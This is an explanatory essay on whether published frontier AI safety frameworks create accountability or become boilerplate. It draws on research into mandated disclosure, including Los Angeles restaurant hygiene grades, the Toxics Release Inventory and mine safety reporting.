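# When published AI safety frameworks create accountability and when they become boilerplate

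## What safety frameworks are and how disclosure is meant to change behaviour

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company states how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do about the results. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The risks are rare and very large. Most frameworks cover models that could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, models that could speed up cyberattacks, and models that could act on their own or automate AI research. Most leave out ordinary harms, such as discriminatory answers, though Cohere's and NVIDIA's include some.

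Safety frameworks matter to outsiders because they are public promises about things outsiders can rarely see. Anyone can try a released model, but almost nobody outside the company can see how an unreleased one did in tests, or how well the company guards the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with a copy run the model. Whether outsiders can hold the company to its promises depends largely on how the company words them, and also on who can check that it keeps them.

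### The parts of a framework

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve published frameworks. All twelve describe safeguards for released models and address oversight and how the company will revise the document. Eleven cover the protection of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stated safeguards when a model reaches them. Nine give conditions for holding back a release, and eight for stopping development. Only seven express an intention to draw out a model's full abilities in testing, which is odd because a test measures very little if the model refuses every question. These figures count only whether a framework includes an element, so a vague statement of intent can count the same as a detailed procedure.

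The thresholds are mostly short verbal descriptions. One in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use such weapons. Microsoft has four risk tiers, from low to critical, and a model moves from medium to high partly when its help to an expert goes from "some assistance" with a known threat to "meaningful uplift" towards a new one. Applying these thresholds depends on what "significantly" and "meaningful" mean, so somebody has to turn those words into a test.

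An invented company, Tern, shows how the parts fit together. Tern's threshold is a model that gives a person with a biology degree but no laboratory experience substantial help in making a known pathogen. Before each release, Tern recruits sixty such people. Half get the model with its refusals switched off, half get an ordinary search engine, and all write a plan for the same task. Outside biologists mark the plans without knowing who had the model. If the model group's average mark is at least one and a half times the search group's, the model has reached the threshold. Tern then applies two safeguards, a filter that blocks requests on the subject and a rule that no employee acting alone can copy the weights. It decides to release the model only after a team of hired attackers has spent 300 hours trying, and failing, to get a full plan past the filter. Tern publishes the marks and the attackers'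 results in its system card, the public report on tests and safeguards that a developer issues with a model.

Few real frameworks spell out the chain like that. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review with advisers from thirty countries, found that many frameworks do not link a model's abilities to their likely effect in the world. The risk threshold is then implicit, and a reader has to infer it from what the company did, such as delaying a release.

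### From voluntary promise to legal duty

METR introduced the idea of AI safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September, and OpenAI followed with a draft in December. In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish such frameworks. Four more companies joined later.

Companies were slower to publish frameworks than to sign the commitments. More than half of the twelve frameworks appeared only in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. The twelve publishers on METR's list of December 2025 were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Twenty companies had signed, so by that count at least eight had not published a framework, and the commitments set no penalty for failing to do so.

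Companies also had an uneven record on earlier voluntary promises. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which AI companies did best on marking AI-made content and worst on securing model weights. It may matter that outsiders can check a picture for a watermark but cannot enter a data centre to inspect its security.

Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The EU code of practice calls for its signatories to set measurable risk tiers.

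### The action cycle

Publishing a document changes a company's behaviour only if somebody reads it and responds in a way the company cares about. The standard account of how this works is *Full Disclosure* (2007), by Fung, Graham and Weil, which compares eighteen disclosure policies, fifteen American and three international. The book covers rules that make an organisation reveal particular facts for a particular purpose, such as reducing deaths or fraud. It leaves out freedom-of-information laws, which open up government in general. Fung, Graham and Weil started out as sceptics and ended, by their own description, as pragmatists.

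Their model is an "action cycle". Nutrition labels, which Congress made compulsory on packaged food in 1990 to reduce heart disease and cancer, illustrate it well:

1. The manufacturer publishes the information on the packet.
2. Shoppers notice the label and understand it.
3. They change what they buy.
4. The manufacturer notices the change in sales, works out the reason, and alters its products.

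On this account, a policy has effects once users change what they do, but it is effective only if the discloser's response then serves the purpose of the law. A policy can therefore have effects without being effective. Shoppers might respond to a label by switching to a cookie with less sugar but more saturated fat, or by picking a healthier cookie and eating twice as many. The label would have changed their behaviour without improving their heart health. Disclosers can also respond before users do, as when managers who expect a bad public reaction make improvements in advance.

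Fung and colleagues argue that disclosed information changes behaviour only if it becomes part of decisions that people already make. It must be useful to them, reach them when and where they make those decisions, and be comprehensible. Users' reactions must in turn become part of the discloser's decisions, so the discloser must care about those reactions and be able to discern them. Most of the policy failures the book describes happened because one of these conditions was not met.

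Disclosure sometimes fails because users can't understand the information or act on it. American employers have had to provide data sheets on hazardous chemicals since 1983, but in one study workers understood only about 60 per cent of what the sheets contained. Better comprehension might not have helped much, because workers who understand the danger still find it hard to change jobs or make their employer change chemicals. The colour-coded terrorism alerts of 2002 were easy to understand, but hardly anyone knew what to do in response.

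Disclosure can also fail on the discloser's side. An American company must give sixty days' notice before it closes a plant or lays off a large part of its workforce, but it made the decision long before, so the reaction comes too late to matter. A cereal maker whose sales fall may blame a rival's advertising when shoppers were reacting to the label. Some disclosers also game the figures. Surgeons whose death rates become public, for example, have a reason to avoid the sickest patients.

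Eight of the eighteen policies had been studied enough to judge their results. Fung and colleagues rate three as highly effective (corporate financial reporting, restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles and disclosure of mortgage lending), three as moderately effective (nutrition labels, toxic pollution reports and workplace chemical data) and two as ineffective (reports on heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania, and notices of plant closures). They report a close match between how well the information fitted into decisions and how well each policy worked, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because there are only eight policies and the same three people made both judgements. Their own list of studies on heart surgery includes four that found the reports effective and seven that found no effect, so another reader might have rated that policy a grade higher.

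The mortgage case is the most relevant to AI. Banks must disclose their lending by race, sex, income and neighbourhood. People who want a mortgage almost never look at the data, but community groups and bank regulators do, and they used it to show that discrimination was common. They could put pressure on a bank when it wanted to merge, because regulators check a bank's record of lending to its local communities before they approve a merger. Banks tended to improve their lending before they applied. The community groups and regulators acted as intermediaries, meaning people who read a disclosure and pass on what matters, and so carried out the second and third steps.

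*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2002) examines why some disclosure systems improve while others decay into costly paperwork. The costs of disclosure fall on a few organisations that know what they stand to lose, while the benefits are spread thinly over people who rarely organise. Even financial reporting, one of the successes, improved mainly after scandals and crashes. Congress gave the securities regulator power over accounting standards in 1934, but companies did not have to reveal which accounting policies they followed until 1963.

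Safety frameworks fit the cycle awkwardly in two respects. First, most of the policies in the book make organisations report facts, such as the quantity of a chemical or the result of an inspection, whereas a framework is mainly a promise about future conduct. To learn whether the company kept it, readers have to wait for a second document, usually the system card, and then decide whether to believe that. The second difficulty is measurement. In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) advise governments to look for other tools when nobody agrees on how to measure the problem, when the risk is hard to communicate, or when the responsible agency lacks the capacity to oversee disclosure. At least the first condition applies to AI, since Bengio and colleagues found no clear method for deciding what level of risk is acceptable.

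### Four questions to put to a framework

Accountability, as the word applies here, means that outsiders can predict what a company will do, check whether it did so, and attach a consequence if it did not. They also need to be able to say whether the promised conduct was any good. That gives four questions:

1. Can an outsider predict what the company will do?
2. Can the outsider judge whether that is enough?
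3. Can the outsider tell whether the company did it?
4. Does anything follow if the company did not?

Tern's framework does well on prediction, because an outsider who has the test marks can tell whether the safeguards will apply. It does fairly well on the second question, because the numbers give critics something to dispute. A biologist might object that a written plan is a poor substitute for laboratory work, or that 300 hours is too short. The framework is weaker on the third question, verification, because the marks in the system card come from Tern, and a reader who wants to check them against evidence Tern doesn't control can only ask the outside markers. The document doesn't cover the fourth question, consequences, which have to come from a regulator, a court, a customer or the press.

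Suppose Tern had written only, "We evaluate our models for severe risks and apply appropriate safeguards where warranted." This is boilerplate, because it would fit any AI company and it is hard to think of conduct that would clearly breach it. It fails the first question because it makes no definite promise, and it fails the later ones because that leaves nothing to assess or check.

Even a precise framework can fail. A company could set an exact threshold so high that no model would reach it for years, which would make its conduct predictable but inadequate. It could also write a strict rule and amend it the week before the rule applied, since all twelve frameworks provide for revision.

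There is a reasonable argument for looser wording. Microsoft's framework defends qualitative thresholds by arguing that the science of risk assessment is young and a company needs flexibility across different models. Tests do become outdated, and a numerical threshold that made sense one year can make little sense the next. But looser wording makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is adjusting to new evidence or backing out of a promise.

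### The case against mandated disclosure

Some scholars would consider disclosure the wrong tool. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) found several hundred statutes requiring disclosure in California, Michigan and Illinois, surveyed the research on whether such rules work, and concluded that they generally do not. Lawmakers have to pick the right facts, disclosers have to assemble and present them properly, and readers have to find, understand and use them. Few mandates meet all these conditions. People also dislike hard decisions and avoid reading about them, and each new disclosure takes attention from the others.

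*More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014), the book that grew out of the article, concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good." *TMI?* (Bubb, 2015), a review of the book, cites its count of forty-nine disclosure documents at a typical mortgage closing and the admission of Richard Posner, a federal judge, about his own home loan: "I didn't read, I just signed."

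One of these harms is that an empty disclosure can protect the company that makes it. American courts can strike an oppressive term out of a contract, often because the company hid it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider point out that once the company has handed over the correct form, the customer can no longer say that the term was hidden. An AI company in court might try to use a published framework in much the same way.

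Ben-Shahar and Schneider dispute the usual reply that the public need not read disclosures because a few expert readers can do it for everyone. They argue that if there were enough expert readers, companies would already be disclosing voluntarily to please them. They add that businesses can often spot careful readers and give them better terms than everyone else gets, and that consumer watchdogs can find out what they need without mandatory disclosure, often from their own product tests.

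These answers are good for credit cards but weaker for AI. The authors themselves allow that expert readers can protect others in a market where the seller must treat readers and non-readers alike. A decision to release a model that could help with a bioweapon fits that description, because the company cannot make the world safer only for the few people who studied its framework. A watchdog also cannot discover the most important facts by testing, since it has no access to unreleased models or to the security around the weights. The mortgage data also count against the sceptics, because the intermediaries relied on figures that banks had to disclose by law. Still, the reply depends on expert readers existing, finding something definite in the text, and wanting what the public wants. Weil and colleagues, who think well of such intermediaries, warn that the intermediaries' agendas can differ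 from those of the people they claim to represent.

Bubb accepts much of what the sceptics say about psychology but rejects their remedy. He would test each disclosure separately and keep those that work, even if they work for reasons their designers did not have in mind. For example, when Starbucks had to post calorie counts, the calories in an average purchase fell by 6 per cent, although surveys found no significant improvement in customers' knowledge of calories.

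## Restaurant hygiene grades: a format everyone understands

The letter grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows are the standard example of disclosure that works. Fung and colleagues rated them highly effective, and even Ben-Shahar and Schneider made an exception for them. The grades are a good test of how much a simple format can do, because Los Angeles County had already inspected and scored its restaurants for years before 1998, when it began posting the results where diners would see them.

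### From inspection to window

In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens on three consecutive evenings. A month later the county's Board of Supervisors voted unanimously for grade cards, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998.

Inspectors from the county's Department of Health Services visit each restaurant about twice a year, at random times. A restaurant starts with 100 points and loses a fixed number for each violation: five for food at the wrong temperature, five for badly washed utensils, three for signs of cockroaches, two for a dirty toilet. A score of 90 or more earns an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. A restaurant that scores below 70 gets a card showing its numerical score instead of a letter. The inspector issues the card at the end of the visit, and the restaurant must hang it in clear view so diners can read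 it before deciding whether to go in.

The grade bands are fairly forgiving. A kitchen that keeps food at the wrong temperature and washes its utensils badly loses ten points but still gets an A if the inspector finds nothing else.

Cities within the county could choose whether to require restaurants to display their grade cards. By the end of 1998, 80 per cent of restaurants were in places that required this. Elsewhere, inspectors issued the same cards, but a restaurant with a bad grade could choose not to display it.

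### What happened to scores, sales and illness

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used the new rule to test whether informing customers makes firms improve. They had the results of every restaurant inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998, sales-tax records for 13,544 restaurants, and hospital admissions for all of California from 1995 to 1999.

The average hygiene score rose from about 75 to about 90 over the period, but most of that rise came from changes in scoring. In July 1997 the county stopped counting inspectors' overall impressions, which added about eight points, and a smaller change in March 1998 added a little over two. Jin and Leslie attribute 4.4 points to the compulsory display of grade cards.

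Diners responded to the grade cards. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not vary with its hygiene score. Under compulsory display, revenue rose by 5.7 per cent at restaurants with an A and by 0.7 per cent at those with a B, and fell by 1 per cent at those with a C. The average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so an A was worth about $13,000 a year more than a B. Where display was optional, Jin and Leslie could not distinguish the grades' effects. They suggest that diners had heard only about the compulsory rule and assumed that a restaurant without a card was still waiting for its inspection.

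The health result made the study famous. In 1998, hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 13.3 per cent in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2 per cent in the rest of California. Admissions for other digestive disorders, which hygiene grades should not affect, rose by 2.9 per cent in Los Angeles. The logic of the comparison is:

effect of grades = (*F* in Los Angeles − *F* elsewhere) − (*D* in Los Angeles − *D* elsewhere)

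Here *F* is the change in food-borne admissions after grading began and *D* is the change in other digestive admissions. Subtracting the figures for the rest of California removes the effects of anything that affected the whole state, and subtracting the *D* terms removes the effects of anything that affected Los Angeles hospitals in general. Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory grades cut food-borne admissions by 20 per cent.

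Nearly thirty jurisdictions, from New York to South Korea, adopted restaurant grading after the study came out. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that in 61 per cent of the debates they could identify, officials or commentators cited the illness finding.

### The salmonella outbreak

Ho and his co-authors came to re-examine the result while designing a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle. They wanted to use hospital admissions as an outcome, but the numbers varied too much for them to detect even a 20 per cent effect. To see why Los Angeles had been different, they extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses from 1990 and salmonella cases from 1964.

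The longer record shows a large salmonella outbreak across Southern California that peaked around 1994, just before Jin and Leslie's data begin. Its main source appears to have been contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. Salmonella accounted for 61 per cent of the food-borne admissions in the original study, so any recovery from the outbreak would look like a general improvement in food safety. Neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades, recovered at least as quickly:

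| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Los Angeles | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test. They applied the original model to the rest of Southern California, as though those counties had introduced grades in 1998, and found an apparent effect statistically indistinguishable from the one in Los Angeles.

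They also found that the model wrongly assumed food-borne and other digestive admissions followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when one was falling and the other rising. Correcting this, with the rest of California still as the comparison, cut the estimated fall in admissions from about 27 per cent in their data to about 18 per cent. When they compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California instead, the estimated fall was zero.

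But the data are too noisy to show whether the grades prevented any illness. The margin of error around that zero includes a true fall of nearly 18 per cent, and Ho and colleagues concede in an earlier version of their paper that the better designs lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects.

Jin and Leslie (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply*, defend part of the original finding. They report that food-borne admissions in Los Angeles fell markedly against central and Northern California, but concede that the fall is insignificant against the rest of Southern California. They argue that this may be because the benefits of grading spilled over into neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, reply that the region covers ten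 counties and that San Diego is as far from Los Angeles as Hartford is from New York. A spillover should also have started in Los Angeles and spread gradually as inspectors worked through more than 20,000 restaurants. The drop instead appears everywhere at once, in the first quarter of 1998, which makes the outbreak the more likely explanation.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the early steps of the action cycle still have support: diners saw the cards and changed where they ate, and restaurants had money at stake. Little evidence remains for the last step, less illness. Fung and colleagues judged restaurant grades "highly effective" based entirely on Los Angeles studies, so their judgment now looks too generous.

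### Crowding at the cut-off

Even the rise in scores may partly reflect lenient grading, because inspectors knew what a grade was worth. Suppose an inspector finds food at the wrong temperature, badly washed utensils and a dirty toilet. The deductions total twelve points, so the restaurant scores 88 and gets a B. If the inspector overlooks the toilet, the restaurant scores 90 and gets an A, which Jin and Leslie estimate is worth about $13,000 a year. A restaurant that scores 96 with the toilet deduction would get an A either way.

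Suppose there are eighty restaurants, ten at each score from 86 to 93. The forty with 90 or more deserve an A. If inspectors raise every 88 and 89 to 90, thirty restaurants have a score of exactly 90, none has 88 or 89, and sixty have an A. The share of A grades rises from half to three-quarters without any kitchen getting cleaner.

Jin and Leslie found that restaurants' hygiene scores were smoothly distributed before grade cards were introduced, but afterwards had a large spike at 90 and a smaller one at 80. Restaurants might have cleaned just enough to get an A, but Jin and Leslie think it much more plausible that inspectors were ignoring violations to help them reach that grade.

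Still, some of the improvement was probably real. Points lost for structural faults, such as poor ventilation or damaged walls, fell by 19 per cent. An inspector can't easily overlook these faults, because the next inspector will see them too. The drop is better evidence of cleaner restaurants than the overall score, though it is weak evidence of how staff handle food.

Inspectors who are lenient near a grade cut-off may still be strict in general. *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?* (2025), a study of inspector behaviour, found that some inspectors' reports depend heavily on how a deduction would affect the letter grade, while others' do not. The inspectors whose reports depend on it most appear to be stricter overall.

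Safety frameworks have cut-offs too. At Tern, the invented company, a model group that averages 1.52 times the search group's mark triggers the safeguards and one that averages 1.48 times does not, so Tern has a reason to look for faults in the first test but not in the second. The temptation is stronger than a restaurant inspector's because Tern pays for the safeguards. Giving in to it is also harder to detect, because a company that tests a few models a year will never produce enough results to show the kind of spike that stands out among thousands of restaurants.

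### How good are the inspections?

In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten other jurisdictions, focusing on San Diego and New York. San Diego has graded restaurants since 1947, and nearly all of them get an A. Nearly all of them may be clean, but the grade then doesn't help diners choose between them.

New York began posting grades in July 2010. Its grades varied widely, but a restaurant's score in one year predicted little about its cleanliness later. Ho attributes this mainly to inspection criteria that were too complicated for inspectors to apply uniformly. San Diego's underlying scores were more consistent, even though almost all its restaurants got the same letter.

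Scores can differ greatly between inspectors. Ho cites a study of Tennessee in which 190 inspectors had each carried out at least a hundred inspections. Their average scores ranged from 69 to 92, or from below a C to an A on the Los Angeles scale. Some of them may have covered dirtier districts, but the districts would have to differ remarkably to explain the whole gap. The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants* also reports research in which inspectors cite 3.2 per cent fewer violations with each further inspection in a day.

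Grading can make inspection worse. Ho found that New York's grades drew inspectors away from the most hazardous restaurants and towards settling the grades of safer ones. He found no discernible reduction in food-borne illness, although he was writing only two years after the grades began. *Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?* (2015), a draft study of the same city, found that restaurants complied better with the hygiene rules after grading. But it found no significant gain in sales, so the revenue effect in Los Angeles may not hold elsewhere.

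### What people understand by a letter

Diners notice a letter in a restaurant window but may not know what it means. Ho describes a survey in which researchers asked 72 food-safety professionals to interpret a C. Forty per cent said that the restaurant was average, and 32 per cent said that it had problems. About two-thirds of them would eat there, compared with 22 per cent of the students surveyed. One student thought that C stood for "compliant". In Tennessee, where the state inspected restaurants twice a year, more than half of the two thousand adults in a telephone survey believed that inspectors should visit at least twelve times a year.

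The misunderstanding probably makes people trust a good grade too much. A diner who sees an A may think it applies to tonight's dinner, when it is based on one visit that may have happened five months ago. Readers may also put too much trust in the scores that outside groups give AI companies, because a letter or number is easy to grasp without knowing how much the scorer was able to inspect.

The way scores are presented still affects how customers respond. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the city of San Francisco and the review site Yelp, tested hygiene scores on restaurants' Yelp pages. Posting the scores cut customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 per cent relative to the others. An alert added later, only for restaurants with poor conditions and high-risk violations, cut intentions by a further 9 per cent. Restaurants that had received an alert were also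 less likely to get a second one. The city already had the scores, so the gain came from showing them when customers were choosing a restaurant and making the worst ones hard to miss.

However, a better display does not fix a bad inspection, and it may hide the inspection's flaws. Ho proposes simplifying the inspection criteria as well as the card, and publishing the full inspection data alongside the letter. Diners would still see an A, B or C, while journalists and researchers could check how inspectors arrived at it. Newspapers have already examined the underlying scores in New York, where a restaurant needs fewer than 14 violation points for an A. They found a suspicious number of restaurants close to the line between an A and a B, a pattern that is not visible from the cards in the windows.

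## Toxic emissions and mine safety records: figures that intermediaries use

The New York journalists who noticed that restaurant scores clustered just inside the A grade used data that most diners never see. The Toxics Release Inventory, an American register of factory pollution, relies even more on such intermediaries. Few people who live near a factory consult it, yet the releases that factories reported fell by 45 per cent between 1988 and 1995. Researchers still disagree about how much of that fall disclosure caused, and about how much of it was a real drop in pollution rather than a change in reporting.

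### What factories report

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate and killed an estimated 2,000 people. Shortly afterwards a leak in West Virginia put 150 people in hospital. Congress responded in 1986 with a law that requires factories to report their releases of certain toxic chemicals every year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the reports for each factory.

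Lori Snyder, a policy researcher who later published as Lori Bennear, sets out the reporting rules in a paper for *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), the proceedings of an EPA workshop. A factory must report if it has the equivalent of at least ten full-time employees and, in a year, makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. It states how many pounds it released into air, water and land or injected underground, and how many it sent elsewhere for recycling or disposal. The list grew from about 300 chemicals to more than 600, and the EPA extended the rules to other industries, such as mining and coal-fired power.

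The reporting threshold depends on how much of a chemical a factory handles, not how much escapes. A factory that uses 9,000 pounds of a solvent can stay out of the register even if it leaks more than one that uses 11,000 pounds and has to report. When the EPA lowered the threshold for lead to 100 pounds in 2001, the number of facilities reporting lead rose from 1,997 to 8,444. Reported lead releases rose by 69 million pounds, about half of it from facilities that had not reported lead the year before.

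Pounds are easy to add up but measure danger poorly. A few pounds of a very toxic chemical that lingers in the body can do more harm than a far larger amount of a mild one, and a pound released in Manhattan reaches more people than one in rural Oklahoma. The form also combines two kinds of chromium, only one of which causes cancer.

### Who reads the figures

A resident who looks up the local factory therefore learns the weight of the chemicals it released and has to work out the risk alone, which most people don't try to do. Boeing told the EPA that its factory in Portland, Oregon, released 1,954 pounds of chromium compounds into the air in 2016, about twelve times as much as the year before, and 5,556 pounds in 2017. The figure stayed around that level for two more years. A ProPublica reporter interviewed 39 people, including workers at the plant, and none of them had heard about the increase.

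Boeing's reports overstated its chromium emissions because the company had counted all the chromium in the materials it bought, although most of it ended up on aircraft or in pollution filters. Boeing agreed to correct the reports after the reporter asked about them. For four years, a public website had shown what looked like an environmental disaster in a large city, with no public outcry.

The evidence on residents is mixed. The economist Sanders notes earlier findings that the inventory did not influence household behavior, but his own study, using house prices, found that households revised their beliefs about local pollution when additional data came out.

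Journalists and campaigners have made much more use of the register. Environmental Defense, a campaign group, built a website called Scorecard where people could compare pollution between counties, and the Public Interest Research Group published lists of the worst polluters in a state or region. In 2008 USA Today and a team at the University of Massachusetts used the figures in a computer model to estimate toxic air at schools. *USA Today Article “Toxic Air and America’s Schools”* (2008), by ALL4, a consultancy that advises industry, urged companies that report to the register to look at the results because the newspaper might have implicated them. This is an example of the last step of the action cycle, in which disclosers learn how readers have reacted and why.

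Residents also respond once someone has converted pounds of emissions into health risk. After ProPublica published a national map of cancer risk from industrial air pollution, more than a thousand people living in or near the worst areas contacted the newsroom, and some organised petitions or packed town hall meetings.

Two studies suggest that such attention affects emissions. In the EPA proceedings, Kraft, Abel and Stephan examined 11,353 facilities from 1991 to 1997 to find out why some states had more facilities cutting their releases than increasing them. Membership of conservation groups was the strongest predictor, even after they adjusted for state policy and politics. *Press and Leaks* (Campa, 2012) followed 25,523 plants from 1998 to 2009 and found that plants with more newspapers nearby got more coverage of their emissions and tended to emit less. Neither result proves that attention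 reduced emissions, because places with many newspapers or conservationists differ from other places in ways that are hard to adjust for fully.

### The first release and the share price

The first publication of the data, in June 1989, is a cleaner test because everyone saw the figures at once. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton 1995) found that the figures were news to both journalists and investors. The more pollution a company reported, the more likely newspapers were to write about it.

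To see how investors reacted, he measured abnormal returns, the part of a share's price change that the whole market's movement does not explain. If a share normally tracks the market but falls by 0.3 per cent on a day when the market rises by 0.2 per cent, its abnormal return is −0.5 per cent. On the day the data came out, companies in the inventory had negative abnormal returns and lost an average of $4.1 million in market value. That is a small sum for a large company, but it shows that investors learned something new from the data.

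Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares fell most on the day of disclosure later cut their emissions by more than others in their industry. This is some of the best evidence that publication led investors to react and that their reaction led companies to change. But the companies that surprised investors most may also have been the ones with the cheapest cuts still to make. The study also relied on the emissions that companies reported to the inventory, so a company that changed only its reporting would appear to have cut its emissions.

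Managers gave mixed accounts. In one survey that Kraft and his co-authors cite, more than half of corporate leaders admitted that pressure from community activists had affected their company. In another, from the early 1990s, facilities most often said they reduced releases to protect employee health and comply with regulation. Ordinary pollution law was in force alongside disclosure, so people probably credit disclosure with some reductions that the law caused.

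### Reductions on paper

Suppose a factory in Massachusetts uses 10,400 pounds of a solvent and lets 500 pounds escape. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and lets 480 escape. Its emissions have fallen by 4 per cent, but the register shows a fall of 100 per cent because the factory is now below the reporting threshold and files nothing.

In *What do we really know?*, Bennear (2008) estimated how often this happens. Massachusetts suits the question because state law makes factories disclose how much of each chemical they use as well as how much they release, and the state's form includes an optional question about why a factory has stopped reporting a chemical. According to her 2004 draft, factories reported a chemical one year and not the next in 3,758 cases between 1990 and 1999. They gave a reason in 1,271 of those cases, and two-thirds of the time they said they still used the chemical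 but in amounts below the threshold. She used these answers to predict the reason in the remaining cases.

Nobody knows what the factories released after they stopped reporting, so she calculated the statewide decline under three assumptions:

| Assumed releases once a factory drops below the threshold | Fall in on-site releases, 1990–1999 |
|---|---|
| None, as users of the register implicitly assume | 75.7% |
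| Falling by about a fifth a year, like reported releases | 68.2% |
| Unchanged for ever | 43.1% |

Up to about 40 per cent of the reported decline could therefore be an artefact of the threshold, though most of the decline remains under the middle assumption. When she counted only the factories that had said they were below the threshold, the share fell to at most 17 per cent. Massachusetts factories report much smaller releases than factories elsewhere, so the national share could be higher or lower.

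The threshold distorted comparisons between factories more. Bennear sorted them into four equal groups by total releases and found that up to 45 per cent could be in the wrong group. With the missing releases included, as many as 66 per cent of the factories in the best group would have ranked lower, while 24 per cent of those in the worst group would have ranked higher. Campaigners' lists of the worst polluters are therefore fairly reliable, but companies' claims to be among the cleanest are unreliable.

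Her draft proposed adding the Massachusetts question to the federal form or removing the thresholds. John Dombrowski, an EPA official who commented on the paper at the workshop, praised the work but said this was "not going to happen". His office was then considering higher thresholds to save companies effort. In December 2006 the EPA let more facilities file a shorter form. Congress's audit office, the GAO, warned in *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007) that many communities could lose information. Congress reversed the change in 2009.

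A factory above the threshold can still report the wrong number. Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the air emissions that plants reported with concentrations measured by EPA monitors. Large drops in reported emissions did not always come with similar drops in the measured concentrations. Monitors also pick up chemicals from other sources, so a mismatch does not prove that any one factory misreported.

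Their second test looks at the digits themselves. In many large sets of naturally varying figures, low first digits are much more common than high ones. Under Benford's law, the share of figures that begin with the digit *d* is:

share = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

Under Benford's law, about 30 per cent of figures should begin with a 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with a 9. Where the monitor readings for a chemical followed this pattern, Marchi and Hamilton expected the factories' reports to follow it too. The reports for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not. The test can't distinguish lying from lazy estimation, but either would make the figures inaccurate. Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014) applied the same law to lead reports over time in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* and found that the reports became more accurate.

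The EPA doesn't require factories to measure what leaves their chimneys, which makes lazy estimates easy. Many factories apply standard formulas to their activity levels, and some of those formulas are decades old. ProPublica tried to contact the 200 facilities that appeared to pose the greatest cancer risk to confirm their figures. Of the 109 that answered, 29 per cent found errors. The true error rate may well be different, because a company has much more reason to admit overstating its pollution than understating it.

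The EPA checks the data only lightly. According to its *TRI Data Quality*, staff call facilities that report the largest releases or the largest changes from the previous year. They had contacted Boeing about its Portland plant, Boeing told them the data were accurate, and they apparently did not check further. Oregon's state regulators make each facility show its calculations and then check them. The reporter worked out what had gone wrong from their records, which put the plant's 2016 emissions of the cancer-causing form of chromium at 0.53 pounds. Price (2019) reported in *EPA's Inspector General Issues Management Alert* that the inspector general also warned that year that some of the published data were inaccurate.

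Still, the figures are informative. Currie and Schmieder (2008), in *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health*, matched them to American birth and death records and found that higher releases were associated with shorter pregnancies and lower birth weight. Figures that factories had invented would be unlikely to predict those outcomes. Toxic releases probably did fall, though by less than the register implies, and disclosure was probably one of several causes.

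### Mine safety: old facts in a new place

Factory emissions were secret before 1989, so the inventory both made the facts public and led particular people to read them. Researchers can study the second effect separately in the safety records of American mines. The Mine Safety and Health Administration, a federal agency, was already posting each mine's injuries and citations (inspectors' formal findings that a mine has broken a safety rule) on its website. In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to repeat the information in their financial reports.

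*How Disclosure Requirements Move Markets* describes the SEC's 2011 rules, which require mine owners' quarterly and annual reports to include specified violations and orders, related penalties and legal actions, and deaths. Owners must also make a separate filing if an inspector issues an imminent danger order, which signals an especially serious breach.

*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compares mines whose owners are registered with the SEC with mines whose owners are not. The same safety agency regulates both groups and posted the records of both on its website. According to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, the study covers 151 SEC-registered owners and counts citations per hour of inspection, so a mine does not look safer merely because inspectors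 spent less time there.

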